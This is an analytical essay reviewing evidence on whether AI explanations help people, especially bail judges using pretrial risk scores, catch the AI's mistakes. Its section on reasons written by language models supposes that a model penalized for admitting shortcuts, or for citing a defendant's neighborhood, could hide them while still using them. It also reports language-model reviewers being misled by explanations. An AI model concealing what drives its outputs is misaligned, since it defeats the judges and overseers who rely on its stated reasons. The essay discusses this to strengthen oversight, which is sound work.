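*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies from 2021. In the first, by Bansal and colleagues, explanations led people to accept more of the AI's incorrect recommendations and did not improve the joint performance of the person and the AI. In the second, by Jesus and colleagues, people with feature attributions were less accurate than people with only the raw data.

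### Why explanations can hide mistakes

An explanation can make a tool look competent whether or not the tool is right about the case. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues studied this in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026). They asked 200 people recruited online to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants could change their answers after seeing the AI's, and about half also saw a feature attribution. The researchers had altered some of the data so that the AI was right only half the time.

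Participants who felt they understood the AI's reasoning tended to think it was competent and to hold it responsible for the outcome. People who held either belief more strongly switched more often from a right answer to a wrong one. But among people who held these beliefs about equally strongly, those who felt they understood the AI made fewer such switches. Understanding may therefore help people resist bad advice, as long as it doesn't also make them less careful.

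This evidence is weaker than it may look, because the researchers assigned the explanations at random but could not assign participants' beliefs. People who already trust AI may both rate it as clear and follow it more. The paper's correlations imply that participants with explanations switched from right to wrong 1.14 times on average, compared with 0.85 for those without. With 200 people, that difference could be due to chance.

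Checking an explanation also takes effort. Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* describes an analysis of more than 100 studies, which found that people prefer to avoid mental effort in many kinds of tasks. An explanation may even replace other checks. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), eye tracking showed that participants looked at the explanations and, as a result, looked less at the shift plan they had to decide on. The equivalent in court would be a judge who reads the explanation instead of the file. The explanations did not significantly change how much advice participants accepted, and three participants never noticed them.

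*Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment by Alex Chan of Harvard Business School in which participants acted as lending officers and reviewed real requests for $10,000 loans. They could find out why the AI had rated one borrower as riskier than another, which might have revealed the influence of race or gender, but they often declined, especially when their bonuses depended on repayment. A judge who fears blame for releasing someone may have a similar motive not to examine a high risk score.

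Finally, an explanation can persuade people even if it is unfaithful or contains little information. Lukassen and colleagues cite research by Shymanski and colleagues in which users were as satisfied with empty explanations as with ones they could act on. So people's ratings of an explanation are a poor guide to whether it will help them find mistakes.

### Right and wrong advice about skin

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, measured how much explanations help when the AI is right and how much they harm when it is wrong. They asked 623 members of the public to judge whether the skin marks in 12 photographs each were melanomas or harmless moles. An image model had classified exactly 10 of each person's 12 photographs correctly.

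All participants saw the model's prediction and its confidence level. Most also saw one of three explanations: a heat map of the areas that had influenced the model, similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. The table shows how much participants' accuracy changed, in percentage points, compared with their answers without AI.

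| Display | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Displays that helped more when the AI was right also did more harm when it was wrong. People seem to have followed the AI more with each display down the table. If the explanations had helped them tell good advice from bad, the losses should have shrunk as the gains grew.

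The written explanation comes out best overall only because the AI was usually right. Compared with the bare prediction, it added 4.8 points when the AI was right and cost 6.5 points when it was wrong. If p is the share of cases in which the AI is right, the written explanation has the advantage when

4.8 × p > 6.5 × (1 − p)

which means when p is above about 58%. This assumes that people would react in the same way to an AI that made more mistakes, which may not be true. The overall differences between displays were not statistically significant, but the extra harm from written explanations when the AI was wrong was.

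A hospital that only wants more correct diagnoses might accept this tradeoff. It makes less sense for a court that relies on the judge to catch the tool's mistakes, because the written explanation made people worse at catching them.

Xu and colleagues found that the misleading explanations rarely described features that weren't there, but often treated unclear or partial ones as evidence for the AI's answer. In one case, the AI called a harmless but irregular mole a melanoma. The explanation included "The shape of one half does not match the other half", a recognized warning sign. A participant who compared the explanation with the photograph might well have felt reassured that the AI was right.

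Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task, naming the disease in a photograph. Wrong advice hardly affected the physicians' accuracy, whichever display they saw. In the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes Xu's explanation that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, while lay people use the AI's reasons to form an opinion.

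That may be so, but a simpler explanation for part of the result is that the physicians had few correct answers to lose. Without AI, their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time. A better test would count how often they adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis. The comparison with 320 medical students is somewhat more convincing, because the students did the same task and relied on the AI more.

The physicians benefited from the AI even without explanations. Their accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 points with the written explanation, although this difference was not significant. The physicians' confidence did match their accuracy better with the written explanation.

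### Screening innovation proposals

Every photograph in the dermatology study had a known diagnosis, but many decisions have no known correct answer. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) examined one such decision, the screening of 48 global health proposals for MIT Solve, which holds yearly contests for projects with a social purpose. The 228 evaluators, 72 experts and 156 community volunteers, decided which proposals should go on to the next round.

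The researchers randomly assigned evaluators to judge proposals with no AI, with only a pass-or-fail recommendation from GPT-4, or with that recommendation and a written rationale. When GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal, it also named the criterion that the proposal had not met. Evaluators could settle the objective criteria from facts in the application, while the others required a subjective judgment of quality.

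Evaluators with AI assistance were 9 percentage points more likely to reject a proposal. When GPT-4 recommended rejection on an objective criterion, evaluators followed the recommendation equally often with or without a rationale. On subjective criteria, they followed the advice 12 percentage points more often when it came with a rationale.

This pattern suggests that written reasons have the most influence where people can't check them. An evaluator can look in the application to see whether a proposal meets an objective requirement, so the rationale adds little. When evaluators judge whether an idea is good enough, they can't find the answer in the application, so a well-written argument can sway them. It's also possible that the verdict alone was already convincing on objective criteria, which left the rationale little to add.

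In both versions of the study, adding rationales to the AI's verdicts increased compliance without improving the decisions. The versions disagree about whether an AI with rationales is better than no AI. The conference version, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), covers 3,002 decisions and concludes that people with AI verdicts outperformed people without AI, whether or not they also saw rationales. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) quotes a newer version in which only the bare verdicts improved on unaided decisions.

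According to Wright, the rationales also led evaluators to reject more proposals that an independent expert panel wanted to advance. The researchers call this a loss of "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects the AI's advice. The panel's opinion is a reasonable but uncertain standard, because nobody knows which of the rejected projects would have succeeded.

Expertise did not protect people from these effects, which were similar for experts and volunteers. This seems to conflict with the results for physicians, but Lane and colleagues counted MIT Solve's employees, sponsors and reviewers as experts, and a sponsor may know little about health technology.

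Some evaluators did scrutinize the advice. When GPT-4 recommended failing a proposal on an objective criterion, evaluators who clicked more were more likely to override the recommendation, especially if it came with a rationale. They may have found mistakes by reading closely, or they may have disagreed from the start and looked for reasons to support their view. Lane and colleagues also raise this second possibility.

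*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found much the same in a separate large experiment. Written explanations made people rely somewhat more on the AI's predictions, but people were about as accurate as with the predictions alone, however persuasive the text was. Some early evidence suggested that the most persuasive explanations made decisions worse.

### When explanations help

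Some results are more positive. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the odds of a correct decision were about 16% higher when the AI's advice came with an explanation. Explanations raised the share of correct decisions by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 points with another. The overall effect was only just statistically significant.

Explanations did not help participants catch the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance. They probably did better because they followed good advice more often. Reducing underreliance in this way is a real benefit, but it does not make people a better safeguard against the AI's errors.

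Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) propose that explanations should reduce overreliance when people find checking them easier than doing the task themselves. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* gives the example of an earlier reading comprehension experiment. Participants could check the AI's answer by reading the passage or by studying the AI's summary and explanation. Both were equally hard, so participants tended to accept the answer. A route drawn through a maze is a better explanation because anyone can see within seconds whether it crosses a wall, while finding the route may take minutes.

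Another approach is to show people evidence without telling them what to conclude. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) compared three designs, which gave people a recommendation, only an explanation, or the evidence for each answer side by side. People given only an explanation followed the AI less when it was wrong than people given a recommendation did. But they also failed to follow it in 41% of the cases where it was right, compared with 18% for those given a recommendation and 24% for those who saw the evidence side by side.

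That design might suit a judge better than a recommendation with reasons attached, because it leaves the weighing to the judge. But it has not always worked. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), people using a system based on the same idea made no better decisions than people with other kinds of AI support or none. People who saw explanations also took longer. The AI may not have been good enough to help, because 44% of the people who worked without it outperformed it.

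People may also check advice more carefully if they have to commit to an answer before seeing it. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that requiring this can reduce overreliance. The crowd workers who made a prediction before seeing a risk score also did slightly better than those who saw the score from the start.

The dermatology study gives this idea only partial support. Half of the participants made a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and the others saw the AI's answer first. After both rounds, the two groups were equally accurate, among both the public and physicians. But seeing the AI's answer first seemed to make people more deferential. Compared with those who diagnosed first, the share of participants who were right only when the AI was right was 8.4 percentage points higher among the public, which was not statistically significant, and 19 points higher among physicians given written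 explanations.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) tested another option, warnings, in an experiment where a chatbot steered people toward a hotel that had lower ratings and cost more. Half of the people who got no warning chose that hotel, compared with 13% of those who got a warning at the right moment. A third group got the same warning with an extra step to make them think, and their choices did not differ significantly from those of either other group. The extra step may therefore have made no difference, and there is no sign in this experiment that it helped.

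Judges could easily try committing first in court, by noting a provisional decision before opening the risk report. The danger is that they then stick to that decision, which may be one reason why the eight judges who saw counterfactual explanations disregarded them.

### Checking a forecast

A risk score is harder to check than the solution to a maze, because the event it predicts has not happened yet. A mole in a photograph is already either cancerous or not, and a biopsy can show which, but no one at a bail hearing can check whether the defendant will come back to court.

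A judge can still check three parts of the score:

- the facts that went into it, by comparing them with the court record or asking the lawyers
- the calculation, if the points are public
- the rate for people with the same score, if someone has published a validation study with local data.

An explanation can make the first of these much quicker. If checking one entry takes a minute, checking all nine PSA factors would take nine minutes, which is longer than many hearings. In the fictional case of Jay McGrath, correcting an error in either his recent missed court dates or his past incarceration could lead to a less restrictive recommendation. A display that identified those two entries would cut the checking to two minutes. This is the clearest case in which the account by Vasconcelos and colleagues applies to risk scores.

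But it covers only mistakes in the records. Once the entries are correct, the judge has no quick way to check whether the forecast is too high for this defendant. Here, an explanation is more like a rationale for a subjective criterion, which evaluators followed more often without making better decisions.

Judges may also assess forecasts more like the lay participants than like the physicians. They know the law and have met many defendants, but they never learn what a person they detained would have done if released. Physicians often find out whether a treatment worked or whether a test confirmed their diagnosis, which gives them something to check an AI's reasons against. No experiment has compared judges with physicians on this point, so this is only a guess.

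### Reasons written by a language model

Language models pose a different difficulty because they can produce reasons that had no part in their answers. A model writes text one small piece at a time, each depending on the text before it. If a court asks for a recommendation followed by reasons, the model will tend to write reasons that fit the recommendation, even if something other than those reasons led to it. Lane and colleagues describe such rationales as plausible narratives that match the output, rather than insights into how the model works.

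The gap between the explanation and how the model reached its decision is even wider in the dermatology study. An image model made the diagnosis, and a separate system, GPT-4V, wrote the explanation. GPT-4V could describe features that would support a melanoma diagnosis, but it could not report which features the image model had used.

Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. This can improve faithfulness, since the reasoning is meant to influence the answer, but it may still leave things out. Suppose a developer penalizes a model during training whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut. The model might learn to take fewer shortcuts, or it might take just as many without mentioning them. Someone who read only the written reasoning could not tell which had happened.

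Training a model to give reasons that judges like could have a similar effect. If the model lost points whenever it mentioned a defendant's neighborhood, it might learn to stop mentioning the neighborhood but keep using it. Nobody has shown this in a court system, but the risk follows from how such training works.

One way to test for unfaithful reasons is to change a single fact and run the model again. Suppose a model recommends detention and gives two missed court dates as the reason. Someone changes only the defendant's address, and the model now recommends release. The missed dates are still there, so the address must have mattered, even though the stated reason left it out. (Some models give varying answers to the same question, so the tester would have to repeat each version several times.)

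A judge can't do this in a five-minute hearing, but a court could require such tests on thousands of files before buying the system. The tests would find only the influences that someone thought to look for. They also couldn't guarantee that the model's reasons were faithful in a particular case, because they would only show how it behaves in general.

Lukassen and colleagues provide some evidence against having a second language model review the reasons. They used two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, as stand-ins for human readers in five tasks about forecasts of household electricity use. Written explanations did not make the models more accurate on any task, but did make them more confident, and the mere presence of text seemed to be enough to raise their confidence. When the researchers corrupted the data behind a forecast, models given explanations appeared less likely to flag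 the forecast as unreliable. Both models are fairly old, and newer ones may be harder to fool.

For a simple instrument like the PSA, the published points already give a faithful account of every score. A language model that turned them into prose might emphasize the wrong factor or add a reason that played no part in the score. Software that fills in a fixed sentence for each factor would produce less readable text but could not make those mistakes.

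### What a judge can look up

These problems matter less for claims about the law, because a judge can look up the law. If a statute confirms a model's answer, it doesn't matter whether the model reached it by sound reasoning or by luck.

A stated reason for a prediction is different, as the table shows. All four statements could appear in the same paragraph about a defendant.

| Statement | What the judge can check | What the judge still doesn't know |
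|---|---|---|
| A named statute allows release on these conditions. | Whether the statute exists, is in force and says this | Whether the model left out an exception or a later ruling |
| The defendant missed court twice last year. | The court record | Whether this affected the recommendation |
| People who have missed court twice often miss it again. | A validation study, if there is one | Whether this defendant will |
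| The missed dates are the main reason for the recommendation. | Nothing in the file | Whether this is true |

A judge who checks the legal claim by looking up the statute may still overlook a ruling that the model failed to mention. The judge or the opposing lawyer can find that ruling by searching for it, but studying the case file will not show which facts influenced the model's output.

Mixing the four kinds of statement makes the problem worse. A judge who confirms the two missed dates may feel that this also confirms the recommendation, much as a participant could see that the halves of the mole didn't match and accept that it was a melanoma. To avoid this, a court could have the software print the record entries, the published rates and links to the law, without explaining why the model gave its answer.

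## Court records: what happens when judges get risk scores

Court records show what judges decided in real cases, and often whether the people they released came back to court. The researchers who have studied these records did not test explanation tools, but their results show how much a score changes judges' decisions and whether judges tend to be right when they depart from it. An explanation would be worth adding only if it led judges to decide better than they do with the score alone.

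### A randomized trial in Wisconsin

The most rigorous evidence comes from a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where researchers randomly varied whether the judge saw the PSA's risk scores. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* as the first randomized trial of how risk scores affect judges' decisions in real criminal cases.

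From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff calculated the scores for every case but gave the judge a printout only if the case number was even. The printout showed the scores, the recommendation, and the criminal history and age information behind them. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence, and nobody else knew which number came next, so prosecutors could not choose which cases got a printout.

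In every case, the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and the lawyers sometimes added facts about the defendant's job, family or record. The judge could release the defendant on a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court, or require cash bail. The researchers then tracked missed court dates, new crimes and new violent crimes.

The main analyses cover 1,891 cases from the first year and count only each defendant's first arrest during the study. One judge apparently decided all of them. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compare decisions by "the same human judge" with and without the PSA, and an article on the trial in The Good Men Project also mentions a single judge. (A later summary for the county sometimes refers to "Commissioners", its title for these judicial officers, in the plural.)

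No group in the trial got an explanation of how the facts led to the score. The printout listed the facts, but always with the scores and the recommendation, so the trial can't show whether the list helped.

### How far the judge followed the PSA

The staff calculated the PSA's recommendation even when they withheld it, so we can see how often the judge made the same decision without it. The percentages in the table come from the case counts that Ben-Michael and colleagues report.

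| | PSA withheld (943 cases) | PSA shown (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge required cash bail when the PSA recommended it | 43% | 52% |
| Judge chose a signature bond when the PSA recommended it | 85% | 89% |
| Judge agreed with the PSA overall | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge chose a signature bond, whatever the PSA recommended | 74.8% | 74.4% |

The judge agreed with the PSA's recommendation 70% of the time without seeing it, and showing the recommendation raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points. Most of the time, they agreed because the judge had separately reached the same answer, which is unsurprising because both rely heavily on the defendant's record. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi incorrectly give 70% as the rate at which judges who saw the PSA followed it.

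The PSA moved some decisions toward cash bail and about as many away from it, so the overall share of defendants who got signature bonds hardly changed, which hides both effects.

### Counting mistakes that nobody can see

Ben-Michael and colleagues count two kinds of mistake. The judge can give a signature bond to someone who then gets into trouble, or require cash bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. The records show only the first kind, because nobody knows how a defendant who had to post bail would have behaved if released without it.

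Because chance decided which cases got a printout, the two groups should contain about the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If more of these people got signature bonds in one group, fewer in that group must have faced needless cash bail.

The counts in Imai and colleagues' paper allow a simple version of this calculation for new crimes:

| | PSA withheld | PSA shown | Change |
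|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, then a new crime | 22.4% | 21.3% | −1.1 points |
| Signature bond, no new crime | 52.4% | 53.1% | +0.7 points |

Mistaken signature bonds fell by 1.1 points. Correct ones rose by 0.7 points, so needless cash bail fell by the same amount. Total mistakes fell by 1.7 points, calculated before rounding. Total mistakes rose by 0.8 points when judged by missed court dates, and by 2.0 points when judged by violent crimes.

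These differences could easily be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues adjusted for the defendants' characteristics and found no significant difference in error rates for any of the three outcomes. They also did not find that the judge became better at overriding the PSA correctly after seeing it. The simple comparison for new crimes has a margin of error of about plus or minus 7 points. The adjusted estimates should be somewhat more precise, but the trial may still have missed an improvement of a few points. If explanations had a similarly small effect, a trial would need many more cases to detect it.

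The researchers also used the trial to estimate what would have happened if every decision had followed the PSA's recommendation. Needless cash bail would have been more common than it was under the judge. This is partly because of the local policy built into the recommendation, which called for cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge required it in 25%. It is also because only about 6% of defendants committed a new violent crime. By that measure nearly all cash bail was needless, so whichever approach required it more often was almost bound to do worse.

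The comparison therefore depends on how bad each mistake is. For violent crimes, the judge's decisions are better than the PSA's if needless cash bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as a mistaken signature bond. For missed court dates, they are better only if it is at least 1.63 times as bad. Below those values, the data don't show which is better.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an open language model that newer ones have since surpassed. Its decisions were also harsher than the judge's and included more mistakes overall. The researchers prompted it to explain each decision in detail but did not show the judge these explanations.

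### The complete data

*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports that the PSA still changed decisions modestly over the full 30 months. Among people with a new-arrest score of 5, for example, 45% got signature bonds when the PSA was available and 58% when it was not. Most of the difference came from cash bail of $500 or less, which rose from 19% of these cases without the PSA to 30% with it.

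These changes had no measurable effect on what happened afterward. New crimes occurred in 28% of cases with the PSA and 27% without it. Missed court dates, violent crimes, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The first is that the PSA was bad at separating high-risk from low-risk defendants in Dane County, where the share of people who missed court rose only slightly with the score. An explanation tool could not have fixed this. At best, a faithful explanation would have shown judges why the score deserved little weight.

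Bail decisions barely affected defendants' behavior. The researchers estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave after a more lenient decision but not after a stricter one. If so, even perfect decisions would prevent little crime. But they could still spare people needless bail, so a judge who understood the scores better might do good that would not show up in crime figures.

### Comparing 62 judges with an algorithm

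The Wisconsin trial is good evidence about how one judge responded, but that judge may be unusual. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city that was among the first places to introduce a pretrial risk assessment. The sample had 62 judges, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi.

A judge who releases hardly anyone will see little misconduct by defendants (missed court dates or new arrests), so comparing raw misconduct rates across judges would be unfair. Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 70% of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 70% with the lowest risk scores.

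The difficulty is that the judge jailed some of those low-scoring people. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so each judge saw a similar group of them. Suppose one judge releases 80% of the group, and 14% of those released miss court or get arrested. Another releases 90% and sees a rate of 15%. Extending the line suggests a rate of 16% for a judge who released all of them, which is the algorithm's rate. If the judge we started with had a misconduct rate of 18%, that judge did 2 points worse than the algorithm. (These rates are invented. The researchers used many judges and score cutoffs, and got similar results with several ways of extending the line.)

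On average, the judges' overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have had less misconduct if they had chosen their overrides at random. The other 10%, about six judges, did better. Angelova and colleagues report the same 90% and 10% in the published version of the paper.

### What the better judges seem to know

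The better judges were similar to the others in demographics, political affiliation and years of experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

Both groups of judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, for similar scores, and for defendants who looked similar in the data. Angelova and colleagues conclude that the groups differed in how they used information the algorithm did not have.

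To test this, they trained a model to imitate the judges' release decisions using only the facts available to the algorithm. The better judges outperformed the model, which suggests that the information the algorithm lacked improved their decisions. The weaker judges did worse than the model, so their use of that information seems to have added mistakes.

The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which does little to predict risk, and too little to aggravating factors. They also became more likely to jail low-risk people after a different defendant on release was arrested for a serious violent offense, while the better judges did not. When the researchers surveyed the judges, the weaker ones placed far more importance on demographic factors such as race, while the better ones emphasized mental health and substance abuse. The better judges also emphasized the ability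 to pay bail, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary of the research.

Part of the better judges' advantage may come from the conditions they set for release rather than from prediction. They more often required treatment or counseling, which may have prevented some misconduct. A judge who predicts no better than the algorithm but sends people to effective treatment could still have a lower misconduct rate.

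The findings suggest that feature attributions and counterfactual explanations may not help judges much, because they cover only the facts that the algorithm uses, and good and bad judges already used those facts in much the same way. It might help more to tell judges which other facts are worth considering and which are not, for example that an out-of-state address is a poor reason to jail someone. Angelova and colleagues suggest training judges to focus on relevant facts that the algorithm leaves out, but they did not test such training.

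Another study, by Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), suggests that the current charge leads judges to make mistakes. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, it found that judges often released high-risk people with minor charges and treated low-risk people with serious charges as dangerous. A model that predicted the judges' decisions did better than the judges themselves, much as the imitation of Angelova's weaker judges outperformed them.

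### The arithmetic of overrides

Overriding recommendations at random does harm when most of them are right. If 300 out of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, a judge who reverses 30% at random corrects 90 mistakes but introduces 210 new ones.

To do better, the judge has to override wrong advice more often than right advice. Let a be the share of wrong recommendations that the judge overrides, and b the share of right ones. Overrides reduce the number of mistakes if

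300 × a > 700 × b

which means

a / b > 700 / 300 ≈ 2.3

The judge must therefore be more than 2.3 times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one, which means more than half of the overrides must be correct.

The table shows how an explanation might change the result for a judge who starts slightly below the break-even point.

| | Mistakes corrected | Mistakes created | a / b | Total mistakes |
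|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge never overrides | 0 | 0 | – | 300 |
| Judge overrides 40% of wrong advice and 20% of right advice | 120 | 140 | 2 | 320 |
| An explanation raises both rates by half | 180 | 210 | 2 | 330 |
| An explanation raises only the first rate, to 60% | 180 | 140 | 3 | 260 |

The first explanation makes the judge more skeptical of everything and slightly increases the number of mistakes. The second makes the judge better at telling wrong advice from right and removes 60 of them. An explanation improves this ability only if it raises the ratio. (If the ratio were already above 2.3, more overrides at the same ratio would also reduce mistakes, but simply encouraging the judge to override more would have the same effect.)

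The more accurate an algorithm is, the harder it is for a judge to improve on it. If q is the share of its recommendations that are wrong, the judge must be more than (1 − q) / q times as likely to override a wrong recommendation as a right one. This threshold is 9 if the algorithm is wrong 10% of the time, and 1 if it is wrong half the time.

This helps explain why overrides looked better in Wisconsin than in the mid-Atlantic city. When the outcome is violent crime, nearly all the PSA's recommendations for cash bail count as wrong, so a judge could reduce mistakes by rejecting them at random. In the mid-Atlantic city, Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, so judges could not do well just by being more lenient. Very roughly, 70% of those judges had a ratio of 1 or less, 20% were better than random but below the break-even point, and 10% were above it.

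The calculation gives both types of mistake equal weight. Someone who thinks a needless night in jail is worse than a missed court date, or the reverse, would have to multiply each side of the inequality by the harm involved. Researchers cannot observe a and b directly in court records, because nobody knows whether a recommendation was wrong for someone who stayed in jail.

### Virginia, Kentucky and the pooled studies

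Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024) studied what happened after Virginia adopted a risk assessment instrument for sentencing statewide. Its users often complained about a lack of alternatives to prison. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges frequently departed from the instrument's advice and that the advice had less effect over time.

A defendant's age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient sentences than the instrument advised, while black defendants tended to get longer ones. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that bias may explain the racial difference, but the judges could also have reacted to facts missing from the data.

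Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the instrument's advice to divert people from prison. Fewer people would have gone to prison and sentences would have been shorter, but reoffending would have risen slightly. The simulation assumed that people in prison, if released, would have reoffended as often as released people with the same score. If judges were good at identifying riskier people, reoffending would have risen more than the simulation showed.

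Kentucky's results were similar. Starting in 2011, its judges had to consider a risk assessment. Stevenson's earlier study, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), found that judges changed how they set bail but released only slightly more people, and that they returned to their old habits over time.

Pooled results look more favorable. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of 22 observational studies by Viljoen and colleagues (2019), which found that the odds of incarceration with risk assessment were 0.63 times the odds without it. If half of defendants were jailed without risk assessment, about 39% would be jailed with it. The odds of reoffending were 0.85 times as high, which would lower a rate of 30% to about 27%.

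But more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. Many studies of this kind compare a court before and after it adopts an instrument. Courts that adopt one are often trying to reduce their jail population in other ways too, and crime may be rising or falling for unrelated reasons. Viljoen and colleagues judged the overall evidence weak. The Wisconsin trial, which avoided these problems, found no such benefits.

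A comparison in Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* shows how easy court records are to misread. Among offenders for whom a sentencing tool recommended an alternative to jail, about 14% reoffended when the judge agreed, and almost 26% did when the judge jailed them instead. The study's lead author, Yi-Jen Ho, takes this as evidence that the tool identifies people who can safely stay out of jail.

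The figures could equally mean that the judges were good at choosing when to override the tool. They may have jailed the riskier people among those it recommended for alternatives, who would have reoffended more often whatever their sentence. Or jail may have made reoffending more likely, in which case the overrides did harm. The two percentages cannot distinguish these possibilities, but comparing cases randomly assigned to strict and lenient judges could help.

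### Whether judges rely too much on scores

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign among judges of automation bias, a tendency to defer to automated advice even when other information contradicts it. They point to the frequent overrides, the small effects on decisions, and the declining influence of the instrument in Virginia. Overreliance is common in laboratory studies, however, and lawyers worry about automation bias.

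The Wisconsin data support them up to a point. When the PSA recommended cash bail, seeing the recommendation raised the judge's use of it by about 8 percentage points. Even if all of these extra decisions were mistakes, they would make up only 8 in 100 cases with such a recommendation. (This assumes that seeing the advice rarely pushed the judge in the opposite direction.)

Yet scores sometimes have a large influence. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright thinks recommendations may change the consequences of a decision for the judge. A judge who follows a lenient recommendation can point to the algorithm if the decision turns out badly, which fits what judges say about blame.

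The recommendations may have been right, so this is not necessarily overreliance. If judges had been jailing low-risk people out of fear, a recommendation that made them more lenient could have improved their decisions. Frequent overrides do not rule out overreliance, because a judge could reject many correct recommendations and still accept most of the wrong ones, as the judges with a ratio below 1 presumably did.

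Measuring how much an algorithm influences judges does not show whether they would catch its mistakes. The Wisconsin judge agreed with the PSA in 70% of cases without seeing it, and some of those shared answers must have been wrong. A judge who makes the same mistakes as an algorithm will not catch them, even if the algorithm has no influence on the judge. Human oversight therefore depends more on judges making different mistakes from the algorithm than on their being independent of it.

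Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's conclusion is therefore reasonable as a description of average influence, since judges in these studies did not simply follow the algorithm. It is much less informative about whether judges catch errors. The reviewers note that good studies cover only a few instruments, nearly all in the United States, and call for research over longer periods.

### How opaque judges are

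Judges' own reasoning can also be hard to see. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), Manchanda, Chen and colleagues tried to describe the decisions of 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, with small decision trees that use facts such as the defendant's age and number of previous warrants. In each of the 22,361 cases, mostly the more serious misdemeanors, the magistrate decided whether to require bail money or grant a personal bond, which requires no payment up front.

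The main result makes the magistrates look more predictable than they were, because the researchers first removed the roughly 18% of cases that none of their best trees could predict. In the remaining cases, a tree with at most five levels of questions matched at least 85% of decisions for 17 of the 21 magistrates. With the removed cases included, the best tree matched 78% of decisions for the median magistrate and reached 85% for only four magistrates.

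Even 78% is not impressive, because magistrates refused a personal bond in 82.5% of cases, so always predicting a refusal would be right that often overall. Manchanda and colleagues partly address this by reporting balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to refusals and grants. Balanced accuracy was high for several magistrates, but the researchers calculated it after removing the difficult cases.

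They also compared pairs of similar cases. The results matched 76% of the time when the same magistrate decided both cases, and about 55% of the time when two different magistrates did. The researchers call 55% close to random guessing, which is true only if grants and refusals are equally common in the pairs. Two magistrates who each refused 82.5% of defendants at random would agree about 71% of the time. Agreement of only 55% suggests that some magistrates grant personal bonds much more often than others, unless the sample had an unusually even mix of outcomes.

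The trees also show factors that judges may not mention. Age was among the important variables for all 21 magistrates, whereas only 40% of the judges in the *Federal Probation* survey called it very or extremely important. These are different judges making somewhat different decisions, so the contrast is only suggestive. Older research found a similar gap. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite an experiment by Dhami and Ayton in which a two-factor rule best described the bail decisions of about three-quarters of participants.

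A judge may be no less opaque than a complex algorithm. A decision tree that matches a judge's decisions is only an approximate explanation, and it may misrepresent how the judge decides, just as an approximate explanation of a random forest may misrepresent how the forest works. For one magistrate, the researchers found 1,188 trees that fit about equally well. Trees that fit equally well can rely on different facts, so a good fit does not show which facts the magistrate considered.

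A judge can also state reasons, and the Harris County magistrates wrote theirs on a form. Like a language model's stated reasons, a judge's may leave out what mattered most. A court can test how a fact affects the output of even a fairly complex algorithm by changing that fact and rerunning the algorithm. Nobody can do this with a judge, so in this respect the algorithm is easier to examine.

The researchers read the forms for a sample of 100 cases that the trees could not predict and found three reasons the predictions failed: mistakes on the forms, records from other counties that were missing from the data, and details that came up at the hearing. One defendant had missed court because they were in custody elsewhere. In two family assault cases that looked alike in the data, the magistrate granted a personal bond in one and refused it in the other because the violence was worse.

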